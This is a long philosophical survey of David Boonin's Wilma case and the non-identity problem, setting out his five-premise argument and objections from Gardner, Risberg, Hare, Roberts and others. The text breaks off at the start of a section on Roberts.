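# David Boonin's Wilma case and the non-identity problem

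## The case of Wilma and the argument that she does nothing wrong

The non-identity problem is a puzzle in moral philosophy about choices that determine which people will exist. Some of these choices lead to people who are badly off in some respect but who would never have existed otherwise. Most people feel that such choices can be wrong, but it is hard to say why, because the choices don't make anyone's life worse, which would be the obvious explanation. Derek Parfit, Thomas Schwartz and Robert Adams discovered the problem independently in the second half of the 1970s, and Parfit named it.

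David Boonin, a philosopher at the University of Colorado Boulder, published *The Non-Identity Problem and the Ethics of Future People* in 2014. Most of the book is about a single invented case, involving a woman called Wilma, and a five-premise argument that she does nothing wrong. Boonin ultimately accepts the argument, which very few other philosophers do.

### Wilma's choice

Erik Magnusson (2019) quotes the case at length in *Introduction*, the opening piece of a journal symposium on the book. Wilma has decided to have a baby and goes to her doctor for a check-up. The doctor tells her that if she conceives as things stand, her child will have a disability. The doctor cannot say which one, but she knows that it will be irreversible and will substantially lower the child's quality of life, though not nearly enough to make the child's life worse than no life at all.

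If Wilma takes a tiny pill every day for two months before conceiving, she will have a perfectly healthy child. The pill is easy to swallow and has no side effects, and her health insurance will pay for it. Wilma understands all this but finds two months of pills a bit too inconvenient, so she throws them away and conceives at once. Her daughter, Pebbles, is blind. If Wilma had waited, she would have had a sighted son, Rocks, instead.

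The pills would have done nothing for Pebbles, though it is natural to think at first that Wilma has hurt her daughter to save herself a trivial bother. They treat Wilma, and by the time they had worked she would have conceived from a different egg and a different sperm. Parfit (1984) explains the biology in *The Non-Identity Problem*, part of his book *Reasons and Persons*. A delay of a few seconds almost certainly means a different sperm, and a delay of more than a month means a different egg as well. Parfit claims only that this would in fact happen, so he avoids the metaphysical dispute about whether a person could in principle have come from other cells. Duncan Purves, in an introductory essay also called *The Non-Identity Problem*, gives an argument that needs less biology. Wilma could have had both children, Pebbles now and Rocks later, and they would have been sister and brother,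 so they are two different people.

The case assumes that blindness makes Pebbles's life substantially worse, and Boonin (2019) says explicitly that this is an assumption in *Solving the Non-Identity Problem*, his reply to the symposium. The case leaves open whether the disadvantage comes from the disability itself or from a society that discriminates against disabled people and fails to accommodate them. Sušnik (2021) points out in *The Intuition behind the Non-Identity Problem* that someone who thinks blindness is not bad at all will probably see nothing odd in the claim that Wilma acts permissibly. Such a reader would have to imagine some other condition for the case to seem puzzling.

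The other stipulation is that Pebbles's life is well worth living. Risberg's *The Morality of Creating Lives Not Worth Living* defines a life worth living as one that contains more positive well-being than negative. If Pebbles's life were worse than nothing, one could perhaps say that Wilma harmed her simply by creating her, and the case would be much less puzzling.

### Where the case comes from

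The closest precursor to Boonin's Wilma case appears in Parfit's *On Doing the Best for Our Children* (1976), which describes a woman with an illness that would handicap any child she conceived now. The illness will pass in two months, but she doesn't wait. Parfit compares her child to a patient who loses a leg in an operation that saves his life, because this child could not have existed without the handicap. He then describes a second woman, who plans to become pregnant in a few months and needs treatment now if her child is to escape a handicap. The treatment would not postpone the pregnancy, so if she refuses it she makes that same child worse off. Wilma's case is like the first woman's, though it is easily mistaken for a case of refusing treatment for one's child.

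The best-known precursor to the Wilma case is Parfit's example of a 14-year-old girl in *Reasons and Persons*. She chooses to have a child, and because she is so young, she gives him a bad start in life. The effects last, but his life is worth living. If she had waited several years, she would have had a different child and given that child a better start. Waiting would therefore not have been better for any particular child, although we want to tell her that it would be better for hers. Parfit still believes that she should have waited, and he asks what the objection to her decision can be.

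In the same chapter, Parfit imagines two medical programmes, with money for only one. The first would test and treat pregnant women for a condition that damages the child they are carrying. The second would test women who intend to conceive and warn those with a certain condition to wait two months until it disappears. Either programme would mean 1,000 healthy births a year in place of 1,000 births of children with the same handicap. Cancelling the first would leave 1,000 children with a handicap that doctors could have cured, while cancelling the second would be worse for nobody, since those children would owe their existence to the decision. Parfit still judges the programmes equally worthwhile. He calls this the No-Difference View, which holds that it makes no moral difference whether a choice makes the same people worse off or brings worse-off people into existence instead of others.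 Roberts (2019) notes in *Why Wear Blinders* that Boonin acknowledges the parallel between Wilma and these programmes.

Boonin mostly removed complications found in earlier cases. A 14-year-old mother may well make her own life and her relatives' lives harder, and Parfit allowed that one could object to her decision on those grounds. He said much the same about the effects on the ill woman's husband and other children. Wilma's story mentions nobody else who is made worse off by her choice. She is also one adult who knows the facts and has a remedy that would burden her very little, rather than someone deciding how to spend a health budget. If people still think she acts wrongly, they have little to base that judgment on except the gap between the two children's lives and the weakness of her reason.

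Boonin calls Wilma's case a direct version of the problem, because her choice itself determines who will exist. He pairs it with an indirect version, Risky Policy, which he adapted from another of Parfit's examples. A wealthy society is running out of fossil fuels and must choose a new energy source. A safe source would keep living standards at their current level and do nothing to later generations. A risky one would raise living standards slightly but produce a great deal of toxic waste. Five hundred years later, the waste leaks and painlessly kills tens of thousands of people when they reach forty.

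The society's choice of energy source changes the details of people's lives, including when and with whom they have children, and these small differences spread until, after five centuries, the two policies have produced entirely different populations. (Parfit asks how many of us could claim that we would have been born even if nobody had invented railways and motor cars.) The people the leak kills would never have existed under the safe policy, and forty years of decent life is not worse for them than none. Yet it seems obvious that the society should not choose the risky source. Boonin thinks this is fundamentally the same problem as Wilma's, so a solution to her case would also solve the larger one. Roberts, who agrees with him about Wilma, suspects that the two cases need different answers.

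### The argument

Boonin sets out the argument on page 27 of the book. It concerns Wilma's act of conceiving now rather than first taking a pill once a day for two months.

- P1: Wilma's act does not make Pebbles worse off than she would otherwise have been. If Wilma had waited, Pebbles would not have been sighted, because there would have been no Pebbles. Parfit observes of the 14-year-old's child that it doesn't matter here whether we think causing someone to exist can benefit them. If it can, the child has gained. If it can't, a life worth living is still no worse for him than never existing.

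- P2: If A's act harms B, then it makes B worse off than B would otherwise have been. This is the counterfactual account of harm. To find out whether an act harmed someone, we compare how they are doing with how they would have been doing had the agent not done it. Boonin gives the example of pushing you out of the path of a bus. You skin your knees, but the push has not harmed you, since without it you would have been under the bus.

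- P3: Wilma's act does not harm anyone other than Pebbles. Nobody else in the story loses anything. Rocks may seem to have missed out on a life, but he never exists, and it is hard to see how someone who never exists could suffer a harm.

- P4: An act that does not harm anyone does not wrong anyone. To wrong someone is to do wrong to that particular person, who then has a complaint. If Pebbles did complain, Purves suggests, Wilma could answer that she gave her the only life she might have had.

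- P5: An act that does not wrong anyone is not morally wrong. When Smith steals Jones's wallet there is a victim, and the everyday thought is that wrongdoing always works like this. Roger Crisp describes it as the view that ethics is "person-affecting": any wrong action must wrong someone.

- C: Wilma's act of conceiving Pebbles is not morally wrong.

According to P1, Wilma does not make Pebbles worse off, and according to P2, harming someone requires making that person worse off, so Wilma does not harm Pebbles. P3 rules out harm to anyone else, so she harms no one. It follows from P4 that she wrongs no one, and from P5 that her act is not wrong. The argument is valid, so anyone who accepts all five premises has to accept C.

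Boonin calls C the Implausible Conclusion and distinguishes the non-identity *argument* from the non-identity *problem*. The argument consists of the premises and what follows from them. The problem arises only for people who find the premises plausible and the conclusion implausible, and they must reject a premise or accept the conclusion. C is compatible with the claim that waiting would have been morally better. Boonin considers this claim, which is milder than saying that Wilma acts wrongly, but sets it aside because he does not think it generates the problem.

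In a review that shares the title of Boonin's book, *The Non-Identity Problem and the Ethics of Future People*, Molly Gardner objects that some of his premises are more general than the argument needs. P1 and P3 are about Wilma, but P2, P4 and P5 are about every act anyone ever performs. P4 could simply say that if Wilma's act does not harm anyone, then it does not wrong anyone, and C would still follow. This matters because general principles are more open to counterexamples. In Kershnar's (2015) counterexample to P4, a thief takes a shirt from a rich man who has outgrown it and will never miss it. The thief violates the man's rights and so, it seems, wrongs him without harming him. But this doesn't show that Wilma wrongs anyone unless she violates somebody's rights too. Boonin agrees, but he has to say, rather awkwardly, that even if P4 is not true it "remains true enough" to generate the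 problem, a qualification that Gardner's wording would have made unnecessary.

### What an objection has to do

Boonin counts a reason for doubting a premise as a solution only if it passes three tests, which he calls independence, robustness and modesty.

To meet the independence requirement, a reason for rejecting a premise must have some support apart from the verdict on Wilma. One cannot reject P5 merely because doing so blocks the conclusion (C). Milano uses this example in another review that shares the book's title, *The Non-Identity Problem and the Ethics of Future People*.

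To be robust, an objection must be, in Boonin's words, "strong enough to warrant rejecting any weakened version of the premise" that would still deliver the conclusion. Gardner (2019), in *David Boonin on the Non-Identity Argument*, applies this requirement to P2. The weakened version of P2 says only that if Wilma's act harms Pebbles, then it makes Pebbles worse off. A strange case in which one person harms another without leaving them worse off would refute P2, but it would not be a robust objection, because the weakened version would survive and still support the conclusion. Adding facts to the story does not help either. If Wilma had promised someone that she would wait, then she broke a promise and perhaps acted wrongly, but people condemn her without hearing about any promise.

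Under the modesty test, an objection fails if it implies something even less plausible than the claim that Wilma's act is not wrong (C). For example, Milano notes that if we said Wilma acts wrongly because she acts selfishly, we would have to say that every selfish act is wrong, which is too strong. Boonin defends the test on the grounds that C is not self-contradictory or contrary to any known fact. It only seems implausible, so we gain nothing by replacing it with something that seems even less plausible.

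The modesty test is the most contestable one, because it requires ranking claims by how implausible they are. Boonin often relies on what his colleagues and students think, and a person who finds C outrageous will accept objections that he rejects. He also concedes that a correct moral theory might have implications most people find extremely implausible. So a view can fail the modesty test and still be true, but on his terms it cannot solve the non-identity problem.

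P3 shows how much depends on robustness. Kershnar argues that Wilma harms taxpayers, whom Boonin has overlooked. In the United States the public pays for schooling, and special education costs an average of $35,346 per child a year by one estimate. Kershnar assumes that a blind child costs significantly more, at $50,000 a year. Over 17 years, from kindergarten through college, Pebbles would then cost the public about $650,000 more than a child without a disability. If it is fine for Wilma to do this once, it is probably fine for her to do it four times, bringing the total to $2.6 million. The loss falls on taxpayers or on the people who would have used the programmes the money could have paid for.

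Kershnar thinks Wilma could not defend herself by saying that she never promised not to waste public money. He imagines three poor single mothers who agree to split the costs of a flat for a year. One of them runs up the utility bills and buys lobster and caviar, much of which she throws away, so the other two have to take second jobs. She never promised not to be wasteful either, but the agreement plainly included an unspoken condition against it. Kershnar sees no reason why public benefits should be different.

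The $50,000 is a guess, but the exact figure doesn't matter. Kershnar himself answers the objection. If Wilma is rich, pays for everything herself and takes no money from the state, most people will still think that she does something wrong, so the cost to taxpayers cannot have been what bothered them. Milano mentions brothers and sisters who might get a smaller share of the family's resources, but a similar reply applies, because Wilma's choice looks hardly any better if Pebbles is an only child.

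## Boonin's case for accepting the conclusion

Boonin's defence of the claim that Wilma does nothing wrong has two parts. In five chapters of his book, one for each premise, he considers objections to the premises and rejects them all. In the last chapter, he argues that the conclusion is less implausible than it looks. Gardner reports that Boonin thinks the first part is enough to establish the conclusion, so the last chapter only has to make it easier to accept.

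Boonin weighs how hard it is to accept the Implausible Conclusion against how hard it is to accept what follows from rejecting a premise. Milano points out that accepting the conclusion lets Boonin keep the intuitions behind all five premises. He also thinks it gives the natural answer in cases where other solutions go wrong. In his 2019 reply, Boonin describes Betty, who would slightly prefer to have a child and knows that any child of hers will be blind. She has a son, who is blind. Some explanations of why Wilma's act is wrong imply that Betty's is wrong too, and Boonin finds it far harder to believe that Betty's act is wrong than that Wilma's is not.

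In her symposium paper, Gardner argues that Boonin's own position has implausible implications beyond the Implausible Conclusion. Suppose Shooter shoots Victim in the abdomen and puts him in hospital for two weeks. If he hadn't, someone else would have shot Victim and caused the same injuries. Victim is no worse off than he would otherwise have been, so P2 implies that Shooter does not harm him. Boonin accepts this and defends it with another case. Philip is on a runaway trolley that is about to hit a wall and kill him. You pull a switch, and the trolley hits a different wall and kills him at the same moment. Boonin thinks you clearly haven't harmed Philip. Gardner suspects that we are really noticing how weak the reason against pulling the switch is, and that reason could be weak even if you do harm him.

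Boonin replies that we can imagine a falling tree moving the switch. Trees don't act for reasons, yet it still seems to him that the tree does Philip no harm. This is a good answer about Philip but a weaker one about Shooter. Boonin can say that Shooter causes Victim to be in a harmed state without harming him, but many people will find that hard to believe when Victim has a bullet wound.

### Why our judgment might mislead us

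Boonin (2008) defended accepting the conclusion in *How to Solve the Non-Identity Problem*, six years before the book. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* summarises his explanation of why our moral feelings go wrong in non-identity cases. Choices that lead to somebody being badly off usually make that person worse off, and we are used to reacting to this pattern. Non-identity cases don't fit the pattern, but we find it hard to keep this "present before our mind's eye", so we react as though they were ordinary cases of harm.

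The encyclopedia's objection is that philosophers have had the distinction clearly in mind since Parfit and still feel that these choices are wrong, for example when a community uses up its natural resources and leaves people centuries later with much poorer lives. This does not refute Boonin, because a reaction can persist after people learn that it is misplaced, just as someone who has measured two lines and found them equal may still see one as longer. But if confusion caused the feeling, we would expect it to weaken as people came to understand the case, and among philosophers it mostly hasn't. Perhaps people simply care how well off future people will be, whoever they turn out to be, which would explain the reaction equally well.

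Roberts describes an analogy with famine relief that Boonin also uses in his last chapter. Someone could save a child from starving, with little burden to himself and none to anyone else, but does not. Boonin thinks this person is within his rights and does nothing positively immoral. If we can say that about someone who lets an existing child die, it should be easier to say it about Wilma, whose choice is worse for nobody. Roberts agrees with Boonin about Wilma but doubts that we do excuse the person who lets the child starve. The analogy can therefore persuade only people who already think we owe very little to strangers.

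### Blind child, no child, sighted child

Kershnar thinks the best of the supplementary arguments is one that builds up to Wilma's choice from two easier ones. It has three premises:

- A woman who can have either a blind child or no child does nothing immoral if she has the blind child.

- A woman who can have either no child or a sighted child does nothing immoral if she has no child.

- Suppose it is not immoral to choose A when the only alternative is B, and not immoral to choose B when the only alternative is C. Then it is not immoral to choose A when the only alternative is C.

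If A is having a blind child, B is having no child and C is having a sighted child, it follows that a woman who must choose between having a blind child and having a sighted one does nothing immoral by having the blind child. Many people who condemn Wilma would accept the first two premises. They would not tell Betty that she must remain childless, or a healthy couple that they must have children.

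The argument therefore depends mostly on the third premise, the principle that links the pairs. It resembles the rule that if A is at least as tall as B, and B is at least as tall as C, then A is at least as tall as C. A similar rule would hold for permissible choices if "you may choose A over B" meant that A is at least as good as B. But a woman is permitted to stay childless because having a child would take over her life, whether or not the childless outcome is just as good.

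Gardner objects that the argument is attractive only because each step concerns what is wrong all things considered. There can be a moral reason against an act that is not wrong. Suppose you promise to meet a friend for lunch but miss it to save a drowning child. You do nothing wrong, but the promise still gave you a moral reason to go, which is why you might apologise later. If you miss the lunch to shop online instead, nothing outweighs that reason and you act wrongly.

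Gardner thinks common sense recognises a reason against conceiving a blind child even when the alternative is no child. Other considerations can outweigh that reason, such as this being the woman's only chance to be a parent. Whatever creates that reason is also present in Wilma's case, so there is a reason against conceiving Pebbles too. But Wilma will be a parent whichever child she has, so the reason is less likely to be outweighed. On this reading, the thinking behind the first premise counts against the Implausible Conclusion.

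Boonin could deny that there is any reason against Betty having her son, since she does not harm him. The first premise would then rest on Boonin's own theory, but the argument was meant to show that his conclusion fits what people already believe.

The distinction also affects how one states the non-identity problem. Boonin treats the claim that Wilma has a moral reason to wait as another way of saying that it would be morally better to wait. The lunch example shows that the two claims are different, since you have a reason to keep the promise although keeping it would not be better. Gardner adds that reasoning like Boonin's would show that Wilma has no moral reason to wait, which is even harder to believe than the claim that she does nothing wrong. If Boonin grants that she has a reason, he has to explain why two months of slight inconvenience outweighs it. He might say that she is free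 to ignore this reason, like the reason to do a stranger a favour.

An example in Boonin's 2019 reply raises a further problem for the linking principle. He finds it plausible that you don't have to donate a kidney to a stranger, and that a donor may choose a blind recipient over a sighted one who would have a significantly higher quality of life. But he says it may well seem wrong to give the kidney to someone whose life is just barely worth living if, with virtually no extra burden, it could go to people whose lives would be far better.

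This example can also be used to test the linking principle, though Boonin does not use it that way. Let A be donating to the patient whose life is barely worth living, B keeping the kidney, and C donating to a patient whose life would be far better. If the options are A and B, choosing A seems fine, and even generous. If they are B and C, choosing B seems fine. The principle then implies that it is fine to choose A over C when those are the only two options.

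The linking principle applies to choices with "only two options", but Boonin's donor has a third, which is to keep the kidney. We can make the case fit by supposing that surgeons have already removed the kidney and the donor can only decide who gets it. Choosing the patient who will gain very little then seems at least as hard to defend, since the donor has no further sacrifice to avoid. Anyone who still has the reaction Boonin describes in this version should reject the principle as it stands.

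Boonin could limit the principle to cases where the difference between A and C is fairly small. But then we would need to know whether the difference between Pebbles's life and Rocks's is small enough, which is close to the original question. The comparison between blind and sighted recipients helps him more, because it supports his view of Wilma without any linking principle. Still, both patients exist and need a kidney, so we can say that the blind patient has just as strong a claim to it, whereas neither child exists to have a claim when Wilma makes her choice.

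### Lives barely worth living

The non-identity argument does not depend on how good Pebbles's life is, as long as it is worth living. Boonin therefore considers a harsher case, which Risberg sets out. The only change is that the daughter Wilma conceives now is Sandy, who has a serious disease and whose life will contain only slightly more good than bad. The premises imply that having Sandy is also permissible, for the same reasons as with Pebbles. Boonin calls this the Most Implausible Conclusion, and Risberg thinks Boonin is apparently ready to accept it.

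Boonin also looks for ways to avoid the conclusion about Sandy. In the book he suggests, without committing himself, that a blind person's life has the same moral value as a comparable sighted person's, while a life barely better than nothing does not. In 2019, he conceded that his attempt to make the conclusion about Sandy more acceptable might be less successful than his attempt with Pebbles, and said it would be helpful to have a "back-up plan", so he brought in the kidney example. He was building on a suggestion by David Wasserman, another contributor to the symposium, that life is a precious gift and one should give it only to somebody for whom it would have significant value. On that view, Wilma may have Pebbles but not Sandy.

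The back-up plan weakens Boonin's case. If the kidney example shows that it is wrong to have Sandy, it also counts against the linking principle, so he would lose his best supplementary argument. As Risberg notes about the suggestion in the book, the five premises still imply that Wilma may have Sandy, so if she may not, at least one premise is false as it stands. Boonin could weaken P5 so that it covers only acts that create lives well worth living, and the argument would still imply that Wilma does nothing wrong in the original case. But he would then have accepted that it can be wrong to create someone even when this makes nobody worse off, and he would need a reason for not extending that concession to more cases.

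### Lives not worth living

Risberg argues that Boonin's premises lead to a much worse conclusion, that it is not wrong for Wilma to have a child whose life will contain far more bad than good. In his version of the case, the child she would conceive now, Dora, has an incurable disease and will suffer greatly throughout her life. Wilma could again have Rocks instead by taking the pills, but again she can't be bothered. Almost everyone will say that it is wrong to have Dora.

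Boonin's argument relies on actualism, the principle that someone can have a property in a possible situation only if they exist in that situation. If Wilma had waited, Dora would not have existed, so she would not have had any level of well-being, not even zero. Dora's actual level, though very low, is therefore not lower than the level she would otherwise have had, so Wilma has not made her worse off. By P2, Wilma has not harmed Dora, and if she harms nobody else, P4 and P5 imply that she does nothing wrong.

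Risberg defends actualism by appeal to a standard rule of logic. From "Dora is tired" we can infer that somebody is tired. If Dora could have a property without existing, such inferences could lead from a truth to a falsehood, and we would have to revise ordinary logic. Boonin writes that a person whose life is not worth living "would be better off never being conceived", but an actualist cannot say this. They can still say that Dora's existence is bad for her, but P2 requires a comparison with how she would otherwise have fared.

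One response is to give up actualism and say that people who never exist have a well-being of zero. Suppose Dora's well-being is −50 and Rocks's would be +80. Dora would have been better off at zero, so P2 no longer rules out that Wilma harms her. But in the original case Rocks never exists, so he too is worse off than he would have been, at zero rather than +80. P2 then no longer rules out that Wilma harms Rocks by having Pebbles, and Boonin is inclined to think that making someone worse off in this sense is sufficient for harming them. If so, P3 is false and the argument for the Implausible Conclusion fails.

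In *Asymmetry and Non-Identity*, Algander considers adding the condition that an event can harm a person only if that person exists. This would help here, because Wilma would then harm Dora but not Rocks. The reason for the condition is that people who don't exist cannot have properties, including that of being harmed. But this is also a reason to deny that they have a well-being of zero, so it is awkward to combine the condition with the claim that they do.

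Boonin reviewed Risberg's paper for the journal and suggested two other repairs, which Risberg discusses in the published version. The first adds to P2 a second way to harm someone. An act could harm a person either by making them worse off than they would otherwise be, or by making them exist in a condition not worth existing in when they would not otherwise have existed in such a condition. Wilma could then harm Dora, who would not otherwise have existed, but not Pebbles, whose life is worth living.

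Risberg replies with a variation on the case in which, if Wilma had not conceived Dora immediately, she would have conceived her an hour later, with the same miserable life. Dora would then have existed in that condition anyway, so the repaired P2 implies that Wilma does not harm her. (In reality an hour's delay would almost certainly mean a different child, but one can imagine Wilma choosing when a doctor implants a particular frozen embryo.) The same difficulty arises in the case of Shooter and Victim, where a back-up cause would have produced the same injuries. The implication is much harder to accept here, since Wilma would count as not harming Dora merely because she would otherwise have done the same thing an hour later.

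Boonin may have an answer, because in his reply to Roberts he splits choices with three options into two successive choices. Wilma could first decide against the pills and then decide whether to conceive now or in an hour. Without the first decision Dora would never have existed, so the repaired P2 allows that this decision harms her, even if the choice of the hour does not. Risberg's example is therefore less decisive than it looks, at least if Wilma really makes two decisions.

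A simpler fix would be to drop the comparison from the new clause and say that an act can harm a person by making them exist in a condition not worth existing in, whatever would have happened otherwise. Risberg objects that this abandons the idea behind P2, that harming people means making them worse off. The account would then have two unrelated parts, and he thinks it is hard to see what would justify it. This lack of unity does not refute the account, but if Boonin allows that Dora's suffering can make Wilma's act harmful without any comparison, critics will ask why Pebbles's blindness cannot do the same.

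Boonin's second repair changes P4 to the claim that an act does not wrong a person if it neither harms them nor violates their rights. Perhaps Wilma violates Dora's rights by giving her a life of suffering but does not violate Pebbles's. Risberg answers that a simpler change would be enough. We could say that an act does not wrong a person if it does not harm them in any respect. This keeps the link between harming and wronging that made P4 attractive. It also blocks the argument about Pebbles, because it seems plausible that Wilma harms her in one respect by causing her to exist with a disability, even if not overall.

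Boonin supported his version with cases such as secretly reading someone's diary, which seems to wrong the owner even if she never finds out and it has no effect on her. Risberg replies that whether the act is harmless depends on what well-being is. If well-being consists of pleasure, the owner loses nothing, but if it consists of getting what you want, she loses something, because she wanted her diary to stay private. And if some violations of rights are harmless, we can combine the two proposals into the premise that an act does not wrong a person if it neither harms them in any respect nor violates their rights. This premise is weaker than Boonin's, and therefore more likely to be true, and it does not lead to the Implausible Conclusion.

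Boonin can resist the claim that Wilma harms Pebbles in one respect. A defender of P2 can say that Pebbles is not worse off in any respect, because she would not have had better sight if Wilma had waited. Risberg notes that people who hold the counterfactual account of harm usually mean overall harm, and he doubts that they can give a good account of harm in a respect. He also counts it against Boonin's version of P4 that it helps to produce the Implausible Conclusion, but Boonin's independence test rules that out as a reason for rejecting a premise.

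Risberg concludes that the argument is unsound. This matters less to Boonin than it would if he thought all five premises were true exactly as written, since he claims only that suitable versions of them are true. But he now needs independently plausible versions that condemn having Dora and still permit having Pebbles, and Risberg cannot think of any.

He traces the trouble to the person-affecting idea behind the premises, which is that an act can be wrong only if it is worse for someone. David Heyd, who holds a strict form of this view, accepts that creating a person like Dora is not wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Heyd thinks it makes no sense to compare a person's existence with their never existing, and that such choices are neither wrong nor permissible but fall outside ordinary ethics. Boonin applies his conclusion only to lives that are not worse than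 no life at all, so he does need to explain why Dora's case is different.

Even a successful explanation of how Wilma harms Dora would leave a related case unsolved. Algander imagines a couple who can have Carl now or Dave later. Both would have lives not worth living, but Carl's would be worse. It seems wrong to have Carl, yet P4 and P5 only give conditions under which an act is not wrong, so they cannot explain this. If we add that it is always wrong to harm someone by creating them, the couple acts wrongly whichever child they have. To say that they should have Dave, Boonin would have to compare how badly off two different possible children would be, then explain why the same comparison does not matter for Pebbles and Rocks.

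## The view that Wilma wrongs her child

Most people who condemn Wilma think she wrongs her child. The first four premises together imply that she wrongs nobody. P3 is only about people other than the child, so anyone who defends this view has to reject P1, P2 or P4.

### What Wilma owes to "her child"

Boonin thinks the most promising objection to P1 comes from Caspar Hare, who distinguishes two readings of phrases like "Wilma's child". The phrase refers to Pebbles, the particular child she has, when read de re, and to whichever child turns out to be hers when read de dicto. The claim that Wilma's child would have been better off if she had waited is false de re, because Pebbles would not have existed, but true de dicto, because her child would have been Rocks, who can see.

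Hare illustrates a de dicto duty with Tess, whose job is to regulate car safety. She brings in rules that make injuries in car accidents much less severe. The rules also affect drivers' decisions, so different people have accidents. Jill has one and suffers a minor injury. Without the rules she would have had no accident, but Jack would have had one and suffered a worse injury. The rules are bad for Jill, yet Tess has plainly done her duty to accident victims, whoever they turn out to be.

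According to Hare, Tess has this duty because her role gives her special duties to accident victims and her choices affect who the victims will be, so she can help them only de dicto. Wilma's role also gives her special duties to her child, and her choice determines who that child will be. Hare concludes that Wilma has a de dicto duty too, and that she fails to meet it by having Pebbles.

Boonin answers that Tess's duty is to minimise harm to accident victims, not to make them as well off as possible. Suppose a healthy driver would fall from a well-being of 100 to 60 in one accident, and a frail driver from 50 to 40 in another. The healthy victim would end up better off, but it would be absurd for Tess to steer accidents towards healthy people when their injuries would be four times as bad. If Wilma's duty is also to minimise harm, she meets it whichever child she has, because neither Pebbles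 nor Rocks would be harmed by being conceived.

This seems right about Tess, but it uses P2 to defend P1. If Wilma harms Pebbles by conceiving her, as Gardner argues, a duty to minimise harm to "her child" would require her to wait.

Boonin also thinks that Tess has her duty simply because she agreed to it when she took the job, and Wilma never agreed to any such duty. He imagines a new doctor deciding which patients to take on. The doctor has special duties to "my patients", and his choice determines who they will be. Hare's explanation implies that he should choose the healthiest people, which is clearly wrong. The example is convincing against Hare, though agreement can't be the source of every such duty, since people who conceive by accident still have duties to their children. But those duties are owed to a particular child who exists, and deriving a duty about which child to have would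 take a further argument.

Janet Malek, a bioethicist, defends Hare in her contribution to the symposium in Law, Ethics and Philosophy (2019). Parfit had dismissed the de dicto reading as a "verbal trick", but Malek points out that before conception there is no other way to talk about a future child. A new graduate can promise to pay her future children's college fees and keep the promise decades later. Malek also objects that Tess chooses among people who already exist, while Wilma does not, and that nothing else is quite like creating a person. Boonin replies that this objection only weakens Hare's argument, which depends on the two cases being alike. I think he is right, and the college example doesn't help much either, because the graduate has made a promise.

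Malek also defends the bolder claim that Pebbles and Rocks are in a sense the same person, since each would fill the same place in Wilma's family. Boonin's main answer is that people who condemn Wilma don't rely on any such claim. They think it is wrong for her to have a blind child now rather than a sighted one later even if the two children are different people, and a theory that denies that they are different cannot explain why that is wrong.

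### Harm without making anyone worse off

Gardner rejects P2. On her existence account, an event harms a person if and only if it causes a state of affairs that is a harm for that person. A state of affairs is a harm for someone if and only if it meets two conditions:

- An essential component of it is a condition in respect of which the person can be intrinsically better or worse off.

- If the person existed and the state of affairs did not obtain, the person would be better off in that respect.

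Pebbles's blindness, or some state closely connected with it, meets the first condition because, by stipulation, it makes her life go worse. It meets the second because she would be better off if she existed and could see. Even if she could not have existed without being born blind, she could in principle gain her sight at 15. Wilma also causes the harm. Gardner compares her with Ted, who blinds Fred by throwing acid in his eyes. Gardner counts both blinding an existing person and creating a person who will be blind as ways of causing the harm of blindness.

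The account must not imply that people who help others harm them. Suppose a surgeon gives a blind man, Jones, dim vision. Jones would be better off with perfect sight, but Gardner argues that the surgeon hasn't harmed him. If Jones existed without dim vision, it would be because the surgeon had not operated, and Jones would still be blind. The same reasoning doesn't show that Wilma avoids harming Pebbles, because if Pebbles existed and could see, it would not be because Wilma had never conceived her. Gardner admits that philosophers have no fully developed theory of when we can legitimately reason backwards like this, from an effect to its cause.

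One attraction of Gardner's account is its implication that Shooter harms Victim, even though someone else would have caused the same injuries. Gardner adds the case of Angry Alastair, who slaps you in the face. He was trying to restrain himself, and would otherwise have torn your arms off. P2 implies that the slap does not harm you. Boonin defends this implication with the case of a police officer who takes a dollar in change from your unlocked car to feed an expired meter, when he would otherwise have given you a $25 ticket. That does seem harmless, but Gardner suspects this is only because a dollar is so little. In her version, the officer takes a bag containing $5,000 from your car, and would otherwise have rammed the car and done $8,000 of damage. It is much harder to say that this officer hasn't harmed you.

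Boonin accepts that these results look odd but thinks that Gardner's account has worse ones. He also argues that harm in her sense need not wrong anyone. If Wilma had blinded Pebbles soon after birth, Pebbles could reasonably resent it and expect an apology. If Wilma harms her only by conceiving her, Pebbles would have to complain that Wilma did the best she could for her, but that she would be better off in a world that Wilma could not bring about. This doesn't sound like a reason for resentment. Boonin therefore suggests replacing P4 with P4*, which says that an act wrongs someone only if it harms them by making them worse off than they would otherwise have been. Gardner would have to refute P4* as well, and Boonin says that she gives no reason to reject it.

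The point about resentment is good, but P4* is too strong. Boonin himself says that the officer who takes the $5,000 may wrong you without harming you, because he has no right to the money. You are $3,000 better off than you would otherwise have been, so P4* implies that he does not wrong you. P4* is also open to Risberg's objection about Dora, whose life would contain far more bad than good. Gardner's account at least allows us to say that Wilma harms Dora.

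Boonin could use a narrower premise, that an act does not wrong a person if the agent could not have left them better off. The officer could have left your car alone, whereas Wilma could not have left Pebbles better off. This premise fits his remarks about resentment, though it doesn't obviously help with Dora.

### Mort and Betty

Boonin argues that the existence account also fails the modesty test. If Mort, who is mortal, would be better off immortal, then his mortality is a harm for him, and his parents seem to have caused it by conceiving him. Since everyone is mortal, all parents would then harm their children, and if this kind of harm is enough to make Wilma's act wrong, it is wrong for anyone to have a child. Boonin makes the same argument about Xavier, who was born without X-ray vision. Xavier's parents could not have given him X-ray vision, but that does not distinguish them from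 Wilma, who could not have given Pebbles sight.

Gardner anticipates this worry by distinguishing causes from mere conditions. If a meteor had not wiped out the dinosaurs, Rome would never have fallen, but nobody says the meteor caused the fall of Rome. Similarly, we don't say that parents cause their children's deaths by conceiving them. Gardner thinks Wilma causes Pebbles's blindness but provides only a condition for the other bad things in Pebbles's life.

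Boonin does not discuss this distinction in his reply, so his example of Mort is less damaging than he suggests. But Gardner needs to explain why blindness and mortality differ in this way. If the explanation is that Wilma could easily have had a sighted child, while nobody can have an immortal one, then the harm to Pebbles would depend on Wilma having been able to have Rocks instead, which is strange.

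Betty, who can only have a blind child, is a harder case for Gardner. Her son would be better off sighted, so Gardner's account implies that Betty harms him just as Wilma harms Pebbles. Boonin infers that if this makes Wilma's act wrong, it makes Betty's wrong too. That doesn't follow, because on Gardner's view Betty's only chance to be a parent can outweigh the harm. But in Boonin's case, Betty only slightly prefers to have a child. If a slight preference can outweigh the harm, it is not obvious why Wilma's slight inconvenience can't. Gardner would probably have to say that the freedom to become a parent has great weight even for someone who doesn't care much about it.

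### What the agent could have done

Roberts also rejects P2, although she agrees that harming people means making them worse off. She thinks we should compare what happened to a person with what the agent could have done for them, rather than with what the agent would otherwise have done.

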